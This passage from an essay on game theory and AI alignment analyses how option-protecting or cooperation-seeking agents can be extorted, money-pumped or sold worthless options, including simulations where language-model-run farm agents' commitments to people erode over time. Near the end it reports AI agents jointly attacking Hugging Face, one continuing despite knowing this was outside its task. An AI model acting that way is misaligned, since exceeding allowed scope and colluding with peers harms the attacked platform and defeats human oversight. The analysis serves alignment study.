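Making A care about money solves only part of the problem, because a partner can still charge an agent for whatever value the agent places on continuing with that particular partner. Suppose A could earn 30 a round elsewhere, values each unit of money at 1, and gets a bonus w for every round in which it stays with B. A will accept any share of at least 30 − w. If w is 0, B has to leave A 30. If w is 20, B can push A down to 10, and if w is 50, A would pay B 20 a round to stay.

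### Options as hostages

An AI system that protects people's options can be pressured in the same way by anyone who can endanger those options. Suppose such a system runs a town's services, and a hacker can shut down the water plant for a day, which would reduce the residents' options by 10 bits. The hacker demands a payment that would reduce them by 2 bits. The system pays if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 20% if it refuses, and the hacker can demand another payment the next day.

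A far-sighted system would take this into account. With a discount factor of 0.9, the residents lose 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 bits if the system gives in every day, but at most 10 if refusing ends the demands. But if the hacker can wreck the plant permanently, the residents lose 10 bits every day, a discounted total of 100, and the system does better to keep giving in. Many of these objectives are meant to prevent irreversible losses, so whoever can cause one has the most leverage over the system.

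People can even gain power by threatening to give up their own options. Heitzig and Potham's formula for everyone's power penalizes inequality to protect the weakest person, so it can reward someone for threatening to become the weakest. With the inequality parameter at 1, the score is 2 when two people have 3 bits each. If one of them gave up all their options and fell to 0 bits, the score would be −0.17. A robot that believes the threat would rather move power between them until the person making it has 5 bits and the other has 1, which scores 0.91.

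Impact penalties protect against some of these threats. Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent by comparing the effects of its actions with those of doing nothing. Suppose somebody threatens to wreck a machine unless the agent hands over a key. The machine would be wrecked if the agent did nothing, so the penalty gives it no reason to hand over the key. But somebody could use the penalty to stop the agent from working. If they will wreck the machine as soon as the agent starts work, then starting work causes the loss, and a large enough penalty stops the agent.

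### Retaliation

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study what prevents such exploitation. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round two self-interested players both defect.

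Repetition gives them a reason to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a strategy called GRIM, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Suppose that after each round there is a chance p of another. Against GRIM, a player can expect:

always cooperating: 3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3 / (1 − p)

defecting from now on: 5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p / (1 − p)

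In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a player who retaliates, cooperating is at least as good as always defecting when p, the chance of another round, is one half or more. At p = 0.9, cooperating has an expected total payoff of 30, compared with 14 for defecting. At p = 0.3, defecting is better, with 5.4 compared with 4.3 for cooperating. A player who never retaliates gets 0 in every round against a constant defector, who gets 5.

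An agent that wants play to continue has to be willing to make play worse for somebody. In the prisoner's dilemma, the punished player stays in the game. Elsewhere, retaliation may mean refusing to trade with someone or revoking their access, which ends their play. Carse's players change the rules when somebody is about to win. Against a player determined to win, the only change that works may be to exclude them.

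The agent must also be willing to carry out the punishment. Party A in the bargaining example could threaten to quit, but its reward depends on not quitting, so B has no reason to believe the threat. GRIM's threat is credible if the players care about the payoffs, because defecting is the best reply to someone who will defect anyway. A designer would have to give A a similar stake in the outcome, or a retaliation rule that overrides the reward for continuing.

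Permanent retaliation is a poor rule when players make mistakes. If each defects by accident once in a hundred rounds, two GRIM players cooperate for only about 50 rounds on average before an accident ends their cooperation. Players can forgive some defections without making defection profitable. In a long game, a player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2, then loses 3 if the other retaliates once. Retaliating two times in three is therefore enough to make the defection unprofitable. The encyclopedia describes a slightly stricter strategy, which forgives a quarter of defections.

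### Many stable outcomes, few of them fair

Retaliation can support many outcomes besides fair cooperation. The folk theorem of game theory shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure on their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stable pair of strategies can have both players cooperating in any fraction of rounds, from none to all.

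Suppose A cooperates in every round while B defects in every second one. A averages 1.5 per round and B averages 4. If A stops cooperating, both defect from then on and A gets 1 per round. A does better to tolerate B's defections as long as the chance of another round is at least about 85%. The ability to retaliate guarantees A more than 1, but not the 3 that both would get from full cooperation.

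The theorem also depends on players expecting that the game may continue. If both know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. (Real people usually do cooperate in long games of fixed length, until the last few rounds.) A player may also be able to bring about a last round, with a move that gives them a prize and leaves them with no further need of the other player. At p = 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 30, so no threat about later rounds deters a player whose prize is worth more than that. This is the most dangerous kind of opponent for an agent that wants play to continue, because it is too late to punish them after the winning move.

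### Extortion by a fixed strategy

A player can also extort without announcing any threat. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that fix the relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. In one of their examples, the extortioner looks only at the previous round and cooperates with these probabilities:

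| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

In the long run, these numbers enforce

extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (victim's average − 1)

so the extortioner gains three times as much as the victim over the score for mutual defection. The victim's best reply is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4, which gives the extortioner an average of 3.73 and the victim 1.91. Remembering more of the past doesn't help the victim. Greed has a limit, however. As the factor of 3 is raised, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33, but the victim's approaches 1, and the victim no longer has any reason to cooperate.

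Press and Dyson simulated a victim that kept making small changes to its strategy to raise its own score. In every run, the victim ended up giving the extortioner the maximum score. Any agent that learns only from its own rewards, without considering why the other player acts as it does, could end up doing the same.

A victim who understands that the extortioner might change strategy is in a better position. The game then resembles the bargaining over 100, in which one side proposes an unfair split and the other can refuse. Compared with giving in, each round of mutual defection lowers the victim's payoff by 0.91 and the extortioner's by 2.73, so the extortioner has more to lose from a long refusal. But if the extortioner has fixed the strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", refusing only hurts both of them.

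People seem to give in to an extortionate opponent when they know it is a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, an extortionate computer strategy scored higher against people than a generous one when the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. *Outlearning extortioners* considers the other side and argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

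### Extortion in a population

Extortion does less well when successful strategies spread. As extortioners become more common, they meet each other more often, and when they do, each gets only the score for mutual defection. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that coercive strategies of the kind Press and Dyson described evolve into less coercive ones, unless they can recognise each other and exploit only outsiders.

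*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) found that extortion can even help cooperation get started. An extortioner does exactly as well as a constant defector in a population of constant defectors, so extortioners can become common there by chance. A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift can then take over. It cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round, and otherwise defects. In the simulations, extortioners remained common only in very small populations, of up to about ten.

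The result changed when the two players came from separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes that live in them, because extortioners then never met each other. Microbes that adapted faster than their hosts did better at first, but in the long run the hosts evolved extortion and the microbes evolved to cooperate with it. In one simulation, the hosts got more than 90% of the surplus. An AI agent that keeps adjusting to people who never change their demands would be in the microbes' position.

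Within a single population, Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies replace extortion unless the population is very small. They used a version of the game in which each player can pay a cost to give the other a larger benefit. A generous player accepts the larger part of any loss compared with full cooperation:

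opponent's loss = χ × generous player's loss

where χ is between 0 and 1. If χ is 0.6 and the generous player's average falls by 1, the opponent's falls by 0.6. The opponent comes out ahead of the generous player but would still have done better to cooperate. No other strategy can displace a generous one by selection if χ is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1), where N is the size of the population. For 100 players, that is about 0.51. When every strategy that remembers one round could appear, the population spent more than 100 times as long near these robust generous strategies as it would have by chance.

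This kind of generosity is close to how an agent should play if it wants the game to continue. The agent doesn't insist on coming out ahead, and it never lets the other side profit from defecting. But the strategy succeeds because agents using it meet and cooperate with each other, a benefit that a single agent facing a single stubborn extortioner doesn't get.

### AI agents that police each other

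In these models, a player who cooperates helps other players, who may return the favour. An AI agent that gives up resources for people's sake gets nothing back from the other agents, so evolution selects against it. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies whether agents could sustain this commitment by refusing to deal with agents that lack it.

In Chassang's model, some farms grow barley and others grow hops, and a farm can make beer only by trading with one of the other kind. Each farm then decides how much beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die in every round, and the survivors take over the vacant land in proportion to their investment. A farm that sends half its beer to people therefore expands half as fast as a selfish farm that makes the same amount.

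Farms that share unconditionally soon lose out to selfish ones. If sharing farms refuse to trade with farms that don't share, selfish farms can't make beer. But this defence doesn't last, because when every farm shares, a farm loses nothing by dropping the rule. Once enough farms have dropped it, selfish farms can find trading partners again. Chassang proves that adding a second rule against trading with farms that lack the first, and a third to enforce the second, only moves the problem to the last rule, which farms can still drop without loss.

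"Norm enforcers" share, and they follow a recursive rule of trading only with farms that have the same rules, including this one. If they send half their beer to people, they can drive out any group of invaders that makes up less than a third of the farms. But selfish farms can drive out norm enforcers that make up less than two thirds. Chance is therefore far more likely to tip the population towards selfishness than away from it. In a population of ten, with rare mutations equally likely in both directions, norm enforcers would be in control only about 0.2% of the time by Chassang's formula.

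Chassang's remedy is a "pragmatic" norm enforcer, which shares its beer and excludes others only when enough farms are like itself, and otherwise behaves selfishly. If it shares at most half its beer, it must not start sharing until two thirds of the farms are pragmatic. A population that can contain only pragmatic and selfish farms is then entirely pragmatic at least half the time, provided mutations are rare enough.

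Chassang also ran simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each farm had a short written constitution that its trading partners could read. After every round, the model revised each constitution based on what had happened, and sometimes a principle was rewritten from scratch. There were ten runs for each starting constitution.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Units sent to people | Trades completed |
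|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Trades only with sharers | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Norm enforcers sent a larger share to people than farms that only insisted on trading with sharers, but they refused so many trades that people received almost the same amount. The pragmatic version did best, by a margin on the edge of statistical significance. Sharing still declined over time in all four cases, and in the first three it averaged only about 6% near the end. The farms' commitments to people gradually weakened, or advice about growth and seeds displaced them, but the farms rarely became openly selfish. To save money, Chassang had set high rates of death and rewriting, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence about real systems.

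The pragmatic farms in the simulation also differed from those in the theory. They kept sharing 30% even with selfish partners, and they relaxed their demands whenever average sharing in the previous round was below 40%. A selfish group that could push the average below 40% would therefore face less exclusion. In the theory, people get nothing while pragmatic farms are in the minority.

All these rules work only if agents can see each other's principles and need each other's trade. Chassang acknowledges that this kind of policing fails if production becomes concentrated among a few producers. It is also hard to check that an agent follows its published constitution in every decision.

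Chassang sees a parallel in the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents exchanged exploits on a message board. One noted that the attack was outside the task's intended scope but continued because its peers were doing it. Another called it unethical and declined, but this did not stop the others. Chassang suggests training agents to recognise such behaviour and report it to people or other agents.

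### Trades that lead in a circle

An agent can be exploited without being threatened. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 each time it swaps an item for one it prefers. If it starts with C, a trader can sell it B for C, then A for B, then C for A, leaving it with C again and $3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, and an agent with no final goal to measure its progress against might seem especially easy to exploit this way.

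An agent that aims to keep the game going can't be traded in a circle if it ranks all states by one fixed measure and trades only when that measure rises. The measure could be the number of reachable states, bits of empowerment or expected rounds of play. Each trade raises it, so no series of trades can return the agent to its starting point. However, the measure must account for what the agent pays, or a trader could take all the agent's money without lowering its score.

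Rewarding changes instead of states removes this protection. Alison Gopnik suggested that children seek gains in empowerment. Suppose a designer rewards an agent with 2 points each time it gains access to a room, deducts nothing when it loses access, and counts each euro as 1 point. A trader can lock the door for free, charge the agent 1 euro to open it, and repeat this until the agent has no euros left.

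An agent may also leave some states unranked. Suppose an assistant protects the options of a user and a bystander and refuses to trade one person's options for the other's. It ranks one state above another only if at least one person gains options and neither loses any.

| State | User's options | Bystander's options |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| B | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| C | 4 bits | 1 bit |
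| D | 4 bits | 3 bits |

The assistant has no preference between A and B, or between B and C, so it might swap A for B and then B for C. That would leave the bystander worse off than at the start and gain nothing for the user. An extra rule prevents this by forbidding the assistant from accepting a state worse than one it has already given up. The assistant then refuses C and stays at B.

A simpler rule, to trade only for a definite improvement, also prevents the loss, because the assistant never leaves A. But if the only way to reach D is through B, the assistant misses D, which is better than A. To avoid both problems, it has to compare whole sequences of trades.

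Philosophers disagree about how much such cases prove. *Money-Pump Arguments* argues that they show incomplete preferences to be irrational. It also argues that an agent can't escape by refusing ever to pay, because anyone who prefers one thing to another must be willing to give up at least a little to get it. *There are no coherence theorems* replies that these arguments rest on substantive assumptions that may be false, so no theorem shows that every agent must maximise a single measure or be exploited. The assistant example supports the second view, since memory and some foresight are enough to protect the assistant there. But a trader who controls the offers can still move it from A to B and then stop, thereby deciding whom to favour when the assistant had declined to choose.

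### Selling worthless options

A fixed measure of options prevents circular trades but not bad purchases. Suppose an agent counts distinct options on a logarithmic scale and will pay 10 euros for each bit it gains. It has 8 options, and a trader offers it 1,016 vouchers for different things nobody wants. Its total rises from 3 bits to 10, so it pays 70 euros. The trader could do the same with near-duplicate options.

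The forest planner would have paid nothing for options that could not improve on the best choice already available. Suppose the agent's best choice is worth 10, and a new option has a 1% chance of being worth 12 and is otherwise worthless. Even if the agent will learn the option's value before it has to choose, having the option is worth only 0.01 × (12 − 10) = 0.02. An agent that averages over a list of possible goals can approximate this calculation, but a trader can still sell it things that help only with goals on the list that nobody has. An agent that counts only the options people use avoids paying for the vouchers, but it may also refuse to pay for options that are valuable but rarely used, such as a fire exit.

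A trader can also create demand for options that *are* valuable, such as by locking the only door to a storeroom and selling the key. The key is worth its price to anyone who needs the room, so a better estimate of its value would not protect the agent. The agent could refuse to pay people for restoring what they took away, but it would then need to know whether the trader had a right to lock the door.
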